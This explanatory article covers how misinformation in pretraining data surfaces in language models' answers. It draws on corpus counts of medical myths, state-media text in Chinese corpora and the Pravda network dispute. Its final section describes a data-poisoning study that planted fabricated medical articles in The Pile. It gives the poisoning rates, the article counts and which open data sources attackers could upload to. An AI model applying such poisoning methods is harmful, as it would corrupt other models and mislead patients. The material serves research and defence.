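# Misinformation in pretraining data and the false statements of language models

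## How false text in training data becomes a false answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word that might come next, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set those probabilities by training the program on a large collection of writing, mostly from the web. Some of this writing is false, including rumours, superstitions, propaganda and bad medical advice. Some is misleading because it is out of date or fictional. Researchers study how much of this text ends up in a model's answers. They count false claims in existing collections, add false claims to training text and question the trained model about them, and test whether filtering the text before training makes the model more accurate.

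### What the model learns to do

*Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), divides training into three stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in the pretraining corpus. Developers also measure the amount of training text in tokens, and C4, a cleaned-up portion of the web, holds 156 billion. In the second stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. In the third, preference alignment, they give it pairs of answers, one marked as accepted and one as rejected, and adjust it towards the accepted one. The last two stages make up post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

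During pretraining, the model goes through each document one token at a time, using the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training program computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the document. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model is given the words "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss is 0.82 if the document continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with "that". The program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

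This calculation treats whichever token appears next in the text as the right answer, whether or not the text is true and regardless of who wrote it or what they knew. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, point out that the procedure treats all content alike and typically gives the model no information about a text's source or date. When web pages give different answers to the same question, training raises the probability of each answer.

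### Three hundred documents against one hundred

Take the words "If you smash a mirror, you get". Suppose that they occur in 400 documents, of which 300 continue with "broken glass" and 100 with "bad luck". Write q for the probability that the model gives to the false continuation and 1 − q for the true one. The total loss over the 400 documents is

L(q) = −300 ln(1 − q) − 100 ln q

which is smallest where 300/(1 − q) = 100/q, so at q = 0.25. The best possible predictor of these documents gives the false answer a probability of one quarter. Its average loss per document is 0.56. A more truthful model, one that gave "broken glass" a probability of 0.99, would have an average loss of 1.16, about twice as high, because it would do so badly on the hundred documents about bad luck. The objective penalises it for being right too often.

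The value 0.25 is also the false claim's support ratio, the share of documents endorsing the claim among those that take a side.

The answer a user reads depends on how the system chooses tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so here the output is "broken glass" every time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so one answer in four is the false one, "bad luck". Developers can adjust these proportions with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the false answer comes up 10 per cent of the time, and at 2 about 37 per cent. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the most common method, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. An evaluator who tests a model with greedy decoding may therefore miss a false answer that ordinary users get fairly often.

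Greedy decoding can also give a false answer when most documents are accurate, because it compares tokens and not claims. Suppose the 300 accurate documents put the truth in four different ways, 75 documents each, while the 100 false ones all repeat the same slogan. The slogan's first word then has a probability of 0.25 and each true continuation only 0.19, so greedy decoding picks the slogan. Disagreement among the false documents makes each false answer less likely. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) gives the general case for a corpus where half the answers are correct. If the error can take N forms, a model that reproduces frequencies gives each false string a probability of 0.5/N. In the mirror example, five different superstitions with 20 documents each would each get 0.05, though sampling would still produce one of them a quarter of the time.

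There is a decent argument that real pretrained models come close to reproducing frequencies like this on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that if a model put systematically too much or too little probability on the strings it rates as likely, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training should remove the discrepancy. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well and the match worsened after reinforcement learning. But a model can match frequencies on average, as a forecaster does when it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain, without matching them on any single question. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory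 answers tend to prefer the correct one. It seems best to treat 0.25 as a baseline from which real models can depart in either direction.

### How the wording of a question changes the odds

So far every document used the same words before the answer. Now suppose that 50 of the 400 open with a phrase such as "what they don't want you to know", and that 40 of these 50 give the false answer, bad luck. After that phrase, the model that reproduces frequencies gives the false answer a probability of 40/50, or 0.8. Without it, the probability is 60/350, or about 0.17. The phrase is twelve times as common in the false documents (40 of 100) as in the true ones (10 of 300), so it multiplies the odds of the false answer by twelve, from 1:3 to 4:1. If a user's question contains the phrase, greedy decoding now gives the false answer every time, even though true documents outnumber false ones three to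 one.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, build a theory on this effect. They hypothesise that reliable sources write alike, that unreliable sources also share features, and that a model infers from the prompt which kind of source it is continuing. They contrast this with what they call the classic view, that a model gives whichever statement was most frequent in its training data. They tested their hypothesis on small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each training line named a source and gave an equation with an invented operator, which had one true and one false meaning. For example, "3 op 2" might equal 5 (addition, true) or 1 (subtraction, false). Truthful sources used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time and untruthful ones at most 20 per cent. The researchers then asked about an operator that certain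 sources had never used in training. The model used the true meaning on behalf of a truthful source only if the training data contained a group of sources that were truthful across operators. When each source was right about some operators and wrong about others, the model answered falsely even on behalf of the most truthful source.

The evidence from a full-sized language model is weaker. Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, to predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be true. It reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65 per cent, above chance but far from reliable. They note that their arithmetic data named the source outright, whereas a real model has to infer it from the text. They also leave open whether the features involved track truth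 or only the style of truthful writing. If they track only style, a model would treat a falsehood written like a medical journal article as though it came from a reliable source.

Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. It may do this without removing the false answer from the model. In the arithmetic models, Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false result from the activations just before the answer, whichever source the prompt named. They suggest that fine-tuning may only have to change which of the two the model outputs. A four-layer network is limited evidence for this, but it is a reason not to infer from an assistant's correct answer that the false text had no lasting effect on the model.

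### Imitative falsehoods and gaps in knowledge

In *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call the resulting errors imitative falsehoods, which they define as false answers that have high likelihood on the model's training distribution. In one of their examples, the largest version of GPT-3 repeated the mirror superstition, answering that a smashed mirror means seven years of bad luck. The definition has no cut-off for "high", so whether an answer with a probability of 0.25 counts as an imitative falsehood is a matter of degree.

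Lin and colleagues contrast this kind of error with a failure to learn. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the product is 152,643. The wrong answer is not one that many web pages repeat. A model that predicts text better should make fewer errors of this sort, but better prediction does not by itself make the mirror answer less likely.

Some facts no amount of skill would recover. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model, three times for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen it often enough can only guess. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must make such errors at a certain rate whatever the quality of its data. The 2025 paper extends the result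 to questions and to "I don't know" answers. For birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates, its bound reads

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question occurs exactly once, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability. For a billion examples, s = 0.2 and perfect calibration, the bound is about 0.19. The proof assumes that every statement in the training data is correct.

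Cleaning the training data can therefore do a lot to prevent errors learned from false text, but nothing to prevent guesses about rare facts. If someone deletes the 100 bad-luck documents, the model in the mirror example has no reason left to predict bad luck, but the birthday guesses would continue. A filter might even add to them by dropping one of only two pages that give a person's birthday, so that the birthday appears only once. Declining to answer would help, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models for discouraging it. Of ten popular benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

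Asking a model the same question several times is a rough way to tell a guess from an imitative falsehood. Guesses made for lack of knowledge tend to vary, like the three birthdays, while imitative falsehoods tend to stay the same because many documents share them.

### Four kinds of text behind a false answer

In the simplest case, an author states a false claim as fact. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a claim on the website InfoWars that DNA contaminants in COVID vaccines can trigger cancer.

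Contradictory documents are a different problem, because a contradiction involves more than one page. The corpus that contains the InfoWars claim also contains the statement by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that most studies suggest the vaccines are safe. The mirror example is another such contradiction. Often one side is wrong, but Ye and colleagues point out that some disagreements are about personal choices or unsettled scientific questions, where neither side can be deleted as false.

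Training data also contains statements that were once true but no longer are. In an example from Ye and colleagues, pages collected in 2020 name Boris Johnson as prime minister of the United Kingdom, and pages from 2022 name Rishi Sunak. A fact-checker who judged each page by its date would mark them all correct. *DYNAMICQA* (2024), a study of facts that change over time, starts from the expectation that a model will spread its probability over several competing answers to questions about such facts.

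The last kind is text that contains a false sentence its author does not assert, as in fiction, satire, quotation and debunking. When Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3, it answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. A debunking article has to state the myth in order to reject it, and the training objective scores the myth's tokens like any others. Only an experiment can show whether the model learns the rejection along with the myth.

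### What counts as a belief, and where an answer came from

Researchers often say that a model "believes" a false claim. The word is useful if it refers only to behaviour, meaning that the model asserts the claim, uses it in related tasks and keeps to it when challenged. A model that believed the mirror superstition in this sense would repeat it when asked, warn of bad luck in instructions for moving house and keep to it when a user objected. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also compares the model's internal representations.

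A single answer is not enough to establish whether a model has learned a fact, because the answer depends too much on the text before it. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes factual recall as highly sensitive to the template of the prompt. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed a false answer on the models for up to four turns. They collected 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, switched to the false answer. When they repeated the question with the whole conversation still in place, the model was right 16 times. When they replaced the conversation with a neutral exchange, it was right 42 times, with the same weights. Someone who asked only once could therefore have reported either that Llama had learned these facts or that it had not. The difference was not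 statistically significant for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same comparison, so its size varies by model.

The same reasoning applies to chatbots that search the web. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the model's weights. A web search adds to the prompt by placing the text of retrieved pages before the question. A template from *ConflictScore* (2026), for example, opens with documents retrieved from the web and warns of contradictions among them. The model then predicts an answer given the question and those pages. If it repeats a hoax that someone posted last week, the hoax was in the search results, and the answer is no evidence that it was in the training data. Nor does a correct answer show that the training data was free of a falsehood, since good pages in the search results can lead the model to answer correctly despite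 a falsehood it learned in training.

Text in the prompt can also conflict with text from training. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment in which prompts gave Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, the wrong capital for a country, such as London for Poland. The model sometimes followed the prompt and sometimes gave the correct capital from memory, which it did more often for countries that were frequent in its training data. Models also seem to hold claims from the prompt less firmly. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models gave up such claims under push-back more readily than models that had learned theirs from training documents.

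To isolate the effect of the training text, an experimenter has to turn off the model's search and keep the claim out of the prompt. Even then, the false answer might have come from other documents in the corpus. The best safeguard is a matched control, a second model trained identically except that the documents being tested state the truth.

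## False medical claims and state propaganda already in open corpora

A matched control requires a second training run, which few researchers can afford for a large model. Most start instead by counting how many documents in a public corpus make a certain claim, then checking whether models trained on that corpus repeat it.

### Counting twelve medical claims

In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched three open corpora for twelve disputed or debunked medical claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that magnets relieve arthritis. The corpora were Dolma (2.3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.2 trillion) and the much smaller C4. Jia and colleagues also tested an instruction-tuned model trained on each corpus: OLMo Instruct for Dolma, Alpaca for RedPajama and Flan T5 for C4.

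They reduced each claim to two keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and used a corpus search tool to find how many documents contained both. Call this number N_total. Many pages mention the two things in unrelated places, so the researchers looked for documents where the keywords stood within 200 characters of each other, and kept at most 100 of these per claim. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled each one as supporting the claim, opposing it or unknown. The support ratio leaves out the unknowns:

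R = n_support / (n_support + n_against)

The estimated number of supporting documents in the whole corpus is

N_support = n_support / (n_support + n_against + n_unknown) × (N_close / N_scanned) × N_total

where N_close / N_scanned is the share of the scanned documents that had the keywords close together.

To see how the two differ, suppose a million documents contain both keywords. The researchers scan 400 of them and find the keywords close together in 100. GPT-4o labels 20 of those 100 as supporting, 40 as opposing and 40 as unknown. The support ratio is 20/60, or 33 per cent. The estimated count is 0.2 × 0.25 × 1,000,000, or 50,000 documents.

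The table gives the results for eight of the twelve claims. C4 has no figures for COVID because it is older than the disease.

| Keywords | Support ratio in Dolma | Supporting documents in Dolma (estimate) | Support ratio in RedPajama | Support ratio in C4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% | 330 | 54% | 95% |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 56% | 75% |
| Gerson (a diet therapy), cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 57% | 50% |
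| Antiperspirant, breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 47% | 54% |
| Vaccines, autism | 31% | 46,000 | 25% | 44% |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% | 27,000 | 35% | – |
| MMS (a bleach solution), autism | 6% | 120 | 5% | 58% |
| Vaccines, microchips | 4% | 330 | 10% | 4% |

An estimated 330 documents in Dolma support magnet therapy, and the same number support the claim that vaccines contain microchips. The ratios imply that roughly 8,000 documents reject the microchip claim but only about 170 reject the one about magnets, presumably because few people take the trouble to refute it. The claim that vaccines cause autism has by far the most supporting documents, and about 100,000 documents reject it.

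None of these claims takes up much of the corpus. If the 46,000 documents on vaccines and autism ran to a thousand tokens each, they would make up 0.002 per cent of Dolma. But nearly a third of the documents that take a side wrongly claim that vaccines cause autism, a problem that a developer could dismiss as negligible by looking only at their share of the corpus.

Most of the supporting documents in Dolma came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Very few came from peer-reviewed papers, clinicians' forums or medical encyclopaedias. Dropping whole categories of site on this evidence would also remove useful knowledge. In another part of the study, for example, commercial health sites supplied 48 per cent of the sampled documents in which "inh" stands for inhalation.

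The individual ratios are rough. If 60 of the 100 labelled documents take a side, a ratio of 31 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The 58 per cent for MMS in C4 corresponds to an estimated eight supporting documents, so it may reflect a handful of pages. Jia and colleagues also found a "shockingly large" fraction of low-quality and duplicated documents, and their method counts every copy. GPT-4o's labels add some error too. The researchers report 98 per cent agreement with human annotators, but for a different task, reading clinical abbreviations.

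### What the models answered

For each claim, the researchers asked the models directly whether there was any evidence for it. They also asked a question that assumed the claim was true, such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" (Chelation is a treatment that removes metals from the blood.) One researcher sorted the answers by hand.

The four general instruction-tuned models tested were the three already named and LLaMA 3.1 Instruct, whose corpus is not public. Their answers to direct questions endorsed the claim 10 per cent of the time and denied it 85 per cent of the time. When the question presupposed the claim, these figures were 31 and 54 per cent. With twelve claims and four models, there were 48 answers for each kind of question, so endorsements rose from about 5 to about 15. Models with extra medical training did no better overall, with endorsement rates of 17 per cent on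 direct questions and 27 per cent on presupposing ones.

The microchip claim is a clear example of how wording affected the answers. All four models denied the claim when asked for evidence. When asked how vaccines contain microchips, Alpaca and Flan T5 produced technical-sounding explanations. The hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues predicts this, since people who ask how the chips get in mostly believe that they are there. But instruction tuning trains models to cooperate with the user, which could also lead them to accept a question's false premise. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

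The twelve support ratios in Dolma average about 32 per cent, so a model that reproduced these frequencies when sampled would endorse the claims about that often. On direct questions, the four models endorsed them about a third as often. Instruction tuning may explain the gap, as may the phrase "is there any evidence", which is probably more common in sceptical writing.

### Ratio against count

Jia and colleagues tested whether the models endorsed the claims that had more support in their training text. They scored each answer 0 for a denial, 1 for a neutral reply and 2 for an endorsement, then added up the scores for each claim. The rank correlation between a claim's total score and its support ratio was 0.28, and the correlation with the estimated count of supporting documents was −0.20. They call neither correlation strong, and conclude that the ratio is the more reliable indicator.

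The claims about fluoride and magnet therapy, which had the highest ratios across the corpora, fit this conclusion, since none of the three models with open corpora denied them. The mirror example also fits, because true text there competed with the false answer. Abbreviations are less contested, since hardly any page disputes that "HTN" means hypertension. For these, the same study found that frequency alone predicts accuracy fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.72.

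The data are too limited to establish the point, though. With twelve claims, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers also split the claims into a half with low ratios and a half with high ones. OLMo's average score was 0.33 in the first half and 0.67 in the second. With six claims in each half, that is a total difference of two points, which could come from one answer changing from denial to endorsement. Alpaca's difference was larger, 0.5 against 1.5, or six points in total.

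Even a correlation would not show that the documents caused the answers. Famous myths attract many debunking pages, which lowers their support ratio, but they also attract attention from people who write instruction-tuning data. The developers of OLMo and Flan T5 used no specifically medical data for instruction tuning, but general data can still include a question about vaccines and autism. Models might therefore deny famous myths because of post-training, even though the support ratio would appear to predict their answers. Models may also be less likely to deny some high-ratio claims because those claims sound more plausible. For example, the claim that fluoride raises the risk of cancer is less absurd on its face than the claim that vaccines contain microchips.

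The abbreviation results also call for caution because the correlations were no stronger for a model's own corpus than for the other two. Alpaca's accuracy, for example, correlated at 0.56 with counts in RedPajama and at 0.64 with counts in Dolma, a corpus it was not trained on. The three corpora draw on similar web pages, so a count in any of them mostly measures how common something is on the web.

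All four general models are small by current standards, with at most 11 billion parameters, and the newest dates from 2024. The 10 and 31 per cent figures are therefore not reliable estimates of how often a 2026 chatbot repeats such claims. The corpus counts remain more relevant because anyone can still download the text and train on it.

### State media in Chinese training text

The twelve medical claims appeared on scattered blogs and shop pages, but a government that controls its press can affect a much larger share of the text available in a language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* through six connected studies, most of them about China.

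A companion page to the study, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the method. The researchers began with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus made from five collections of web pages. They broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and compared these with the runs in news articles that the authorities had scripted and in articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app. They counted a match when the cosine similarity, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, was at least 0.2. For two texts of equal length with no repeated runs, this means that they share a fifth of their five-word runs, a level that texts written independently rarely come near.

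By this measure, 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was far higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, reaching 24 per cent for keywords about the party's plenums (meetings of its Central Committee). Because matches are based only on wording, a critical essay that quotes a long official speech could count as one.

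Companies do not publish the corpora used to train commercial models, and they could have filtered out state media text. The researchers therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and checked whether the models produced the second half. The models did so 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as for phrases from general web text. Some state media text probably survived the companies' filters.

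*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* tests whether the text changes a model's answers. The researchers continued the pretraining of three versions of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, one on scripted news, one on other news from state-controlled outlets, and one on general web text from CulturaX. They then compared each version's answers with those of a Llama 2 model that had received instruction tuning but no extra pretraining. After 6,400 documents of scripted news, the model gave the more pro-government answer to Chinese-language questions about China in roughly 80 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

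The version trained on general web text also became more favourable to the government, though less so, which means the difference between 50 and 80 per cent overstates the effect of the scripting. The gap between the scripted and general versions is a fairer measure. The 80 per cent figure also shows only how often the answer moved, not how far.

The extra training changed some answers greatly. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article in Good Authority by the researchers themselves, describes asking the model in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. Before the extra training, the model answered that China is an autocratic country. Afterwards, it answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system fully reflects people's democracy. The researchers advise caution, because recently added documents influence a model more than those used early in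 training. The extra training also used only state material, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes such documents with billions of others.

The effect also appeared in languages other than that of the documents, most strongly in those with related scripts, such as Japanese. It was weaker in English than in Chinese. Waight and colleagues reasoned that if commercial models had been trained on the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers to the same question without knowing the original language of each, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable in 75.3 per cent of cases. The pattern also held for real users' questions and was stronger in larger models.

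The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each with a dominant language of its own. Answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English where the press was less free, with little difference where it was most free. Most of the models in the original paper had been retired by the time it was published, so the researchers repeated the analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and report that the findings held.

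They acknowledge that no single study proves their case. The experiment shows that state text can have this effect, but only on one older model. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data of the models in which the audits found the expected pattern. The audits also compare languages, which differ in more than the press control of the countries where they are spoken. People writing in Chinese may hold different views from people writing about China in English, and developers may have put less effort into post-training for some languages than for others. The cross-country pattern makes an explanation specific to China less likely, but it doesn't rule out explanations that apply to many countries with unfree media, such as a small amount of text in the local language.

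### Slanted text and false text

Unlike "vaccines contain microchips", the claim "China is a democratic country" is true or false depending partly on what one means by democracy, and the Chinese government has its own definition. A support ratio can only be calculated for a claim that a document can get right or wrong, and much political writing contains no such claim.

A model can pick up a slant even from text that contains no false sentences. Suppose that a government builds ten dams, of which six work and four fail, and lets newspapers report only the successes, which they do accurately. A model that reproduces the frequencies in these articles will treat a dam's success as certain, when the true rate is 60 per cent. A fact-checker would find nothing to delete, and no filter can add the missing reports of failures. A developer would have to add text from other sources or give more weight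 to the independent text already in the corpus.

CSMaP's *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a summary from the New York University centre where two of the researchers work, similarly describes how governments shape what people write, what circulates and what survives online. This can affect language models even if governments don't intend it to. The researchers say in Good Authority they have no evidence that governments have tried to influence models in the past, but they expect it in future. A new collection of 118 million articles, described in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), should make it easier to repeat the matching for other countries' state media.

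### The dispute over the Pravda network

Many observers believe that Pravda, a state-aligned network of pro-Kremlin websites, is already publishing text intended for machines. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it writes nothing original but collects material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, found the sites so awkward for human visitors that it suspected they had another purpose, which it called LLM grooming. Its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines the term as the mass production of false narratives with the intent of manipulating models' outputs. This definition covers two different routes, training data and web search.

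*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard report from March 2025, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2 per cent of cases and were inconclusive in 18.2 per cent. NewsGuard's summary refers to chatbots' "retrieved data" and to search results as well as web crawlers, but some of the press presented the result as a finding about training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

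The dates make training unlikely as the main explanation. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research unit DFRLab, searched for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many training corpora derive. In November 2024 the entire archive held just 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A chatbot on the market four months later can hardly have learned much from them. The count does not rule out training as a cause, because it leaves out the network's sites in other languages and some companies crawl the web themselves.

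Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested a different explanation. A data void is a topic on which good sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. The researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 through their standard web interfaces. They asked each question four times in each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known and widely debunked claims, and five mirrored obscure stories that only pro-Kremlin sources carried.

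Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, cited a Pravda site, and most of these did so while debunking the claim or describing it as unverified. All 34 were answers to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none were answers to the questions about well-known claims. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when a search finds nothing better. They also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions and for withholding its full set of questions and its coding scheme.

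This is good evidence about where the citations came from, but weaker evidence about training. A chatbot that had learned a false claim from a Pravda page during pretraining could repeat it without citing the page, so a lack of citations is not evidence against that route. The citations also do not explain most of the 21 false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the false answers, judging by its rate of 13.5 per cent, and never cited Pravda. Its false answers could have come from other web pages, training data or guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues concede that they did not test the alternatives and that someone could target data voids deliberately.

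More recent audits also point to search as a source of false claims. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of them. The study chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so the figure doesn't show how the models handle ordinary questions, but it suggests that newer models still have this weakness. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos of 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. Demos drew attention to false material that chatbots find on respectable-looking sites when they search.

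Some state propaganda does reach training data. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model without post-training or web search, the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year, before the model's training data ended. In the same test, the model did not reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta removes duplicates and filters pages before training, which may explain the difference. For many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, Common Crawl archived only empty shells because it does not run the script that loads their text, so that text could not enter training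 data through the archive.

Even a word-for-word continuation shows only that the model memorised the article, not that it would assert the story about the laboratories if asked about them. Testing for that would take the kind of questioning that Jia and colleagues used for medical claims.

The situation is different for future models, because by November 2025 Common Crawl held about 40,000 English-language Pravda articles. DFRLab predicts that these will almost certainly skew later models, though they are few next to the roughly two billion pages in each monthly crawl. Based on the medical counts, a better way to judge the risk may be to count the other documents that address the same claims. Pravda's articles may matter little when many newspapers have refuted the story, but they could make up most of a model's training data on the obscure stories that create data voids for search engines.

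*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the training data and filtered Russian-language text by topic. To their knowledge, they were the first to do this when training a language model. Finding out whether the exclusion changed any of the model's answers would require training a second model on the unfiltered text.

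## Medical misinformation planted in The Pile

TildeOpen's developers removed propaganda from their training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead added false text to see how it affects a model. They trained some models on The Pile, a public corpus of 825 gigabytes, and others on The Pile with false medical articles mixed in. Deliberately placing false or harmful text in training data is called poisoning. The poisoning rate here is the share of training tokens that an attacker has planted.

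The clean models are not quite matched controls, because the planted articles replaced ordinary text from The Pile rather than accurate articles on the same subjects. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from the amount of training text on those subjects rather than its falsehood.

### Attacked and control concepts

Most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts, two collections of biomedical papers where outsiders cannot freely post text. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* also shows a significant contribution from Common Crawl. The researchers classify Common Crawl as vulnerable, along with GitHub, StackExchange, YouTube subtitles and a few other sources where anyone can upload text. They classify Wikipedia as stable because its editors moderate it, though they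 concede that vandalism of an obscure article might survive.

According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had 5,000 false articles for each attacked concept and 50,000 for each field, so they attacked ten concepts per field and left ten as controls. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

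The first seven models had 1.3 billion parameters each. One was trained on clean data, and the other six on data poisoned in one of the three fields at a rate of 0.5 or 1 per cent. Each model processed 31.4 billion tokens in 30,000 steps of about a million tokens. An average step included 5,242 planted tokens at the lower rate and 10,484 at the higher. The team trained its own, much smaller models from scratch, although NYU Langone describes the attack as one on GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

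To measure harm, the researchers prompted each model with a concept, or a randomly chosen synonym for it, followed by "is", "symptoms", "risks", "treatment" or "diagnosis". The model continued the text for at least 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Reviewers judged whether hundreds of these passages from clean and poisoned models could harm a patient. None of the models had gone through post-training, so the test doesn't show how a chatbot would answer a patient.

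TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more misinformation about the attacked concepts and more harmful text on medical subjects that the attack had not targeted. The second result would fit the hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues that a model learns types of source as well as individual claims. A model trained on many bad medical articles may continue any medical prompt as if it came from such an article. A simpler explanation is that an article on one drug usually mentions other drugs and diseases.

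### One million tokens in a hundred billion

The study's best-known figure, a poisoning rate of 0.001 per cent, comes from a further experiment on vaccines alone, with models of 4 billion parameters trained on about 105 billion tokens. The researchers lowered the rate in steps, and this was the lowest at which they found a significant increase in harmful passages.

A rate of 0.001 per cent is one token in 100,000, or one million tokens in 100 billion. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the article's own figure of 2,000 false articles for this amount, an average of 500 tokens each. If the planted tokens were spread evenly over training, each step of a million tokens would contain about ten of them.

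The same passage gives a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content, which almost certainly means 4.8 percentage points rather than a relative rise of 4.8 per cent. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of this model's answers were bad. If the rise were relative, the clean model's share would have been about 6.7 per cent, and reviewers would have had to read tens of thousands of passages from each model to detect the difference, but they read only hundreds. With a rise of 4.8 points, the clean model's rate was between 2 and 3 per cent, if both figures are right.

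Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other clinicians, gives the p-value as 0.038. If the test was two-sided, that implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 9.3 percentage points. If it was one-sided, like the tests the researchers ran on possible remedies, the interval just includes zero. The true effect of the million tokens could be tiny, or about twice the reported one. The p-value also accounts only for random variation in the passages the models wrote. Two models trained on identical data from different random starting points would differ somewhat too, and measuring that difference would require repeated training runs.

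The prompts probably also raised the rate. Six of the ten sentence openings used for vaccines concerned risks, dangers, side effects, safety or what a vaccine "may cause". Such phrases are more likely to appear in an article claiming that vaccines are dangerous than in the average page that mentions vaccines, so they should raise the odds of the planted text, much as "what they don't want you to know" did in the mirror example. More neutral prompts might have shown a smaller effect.

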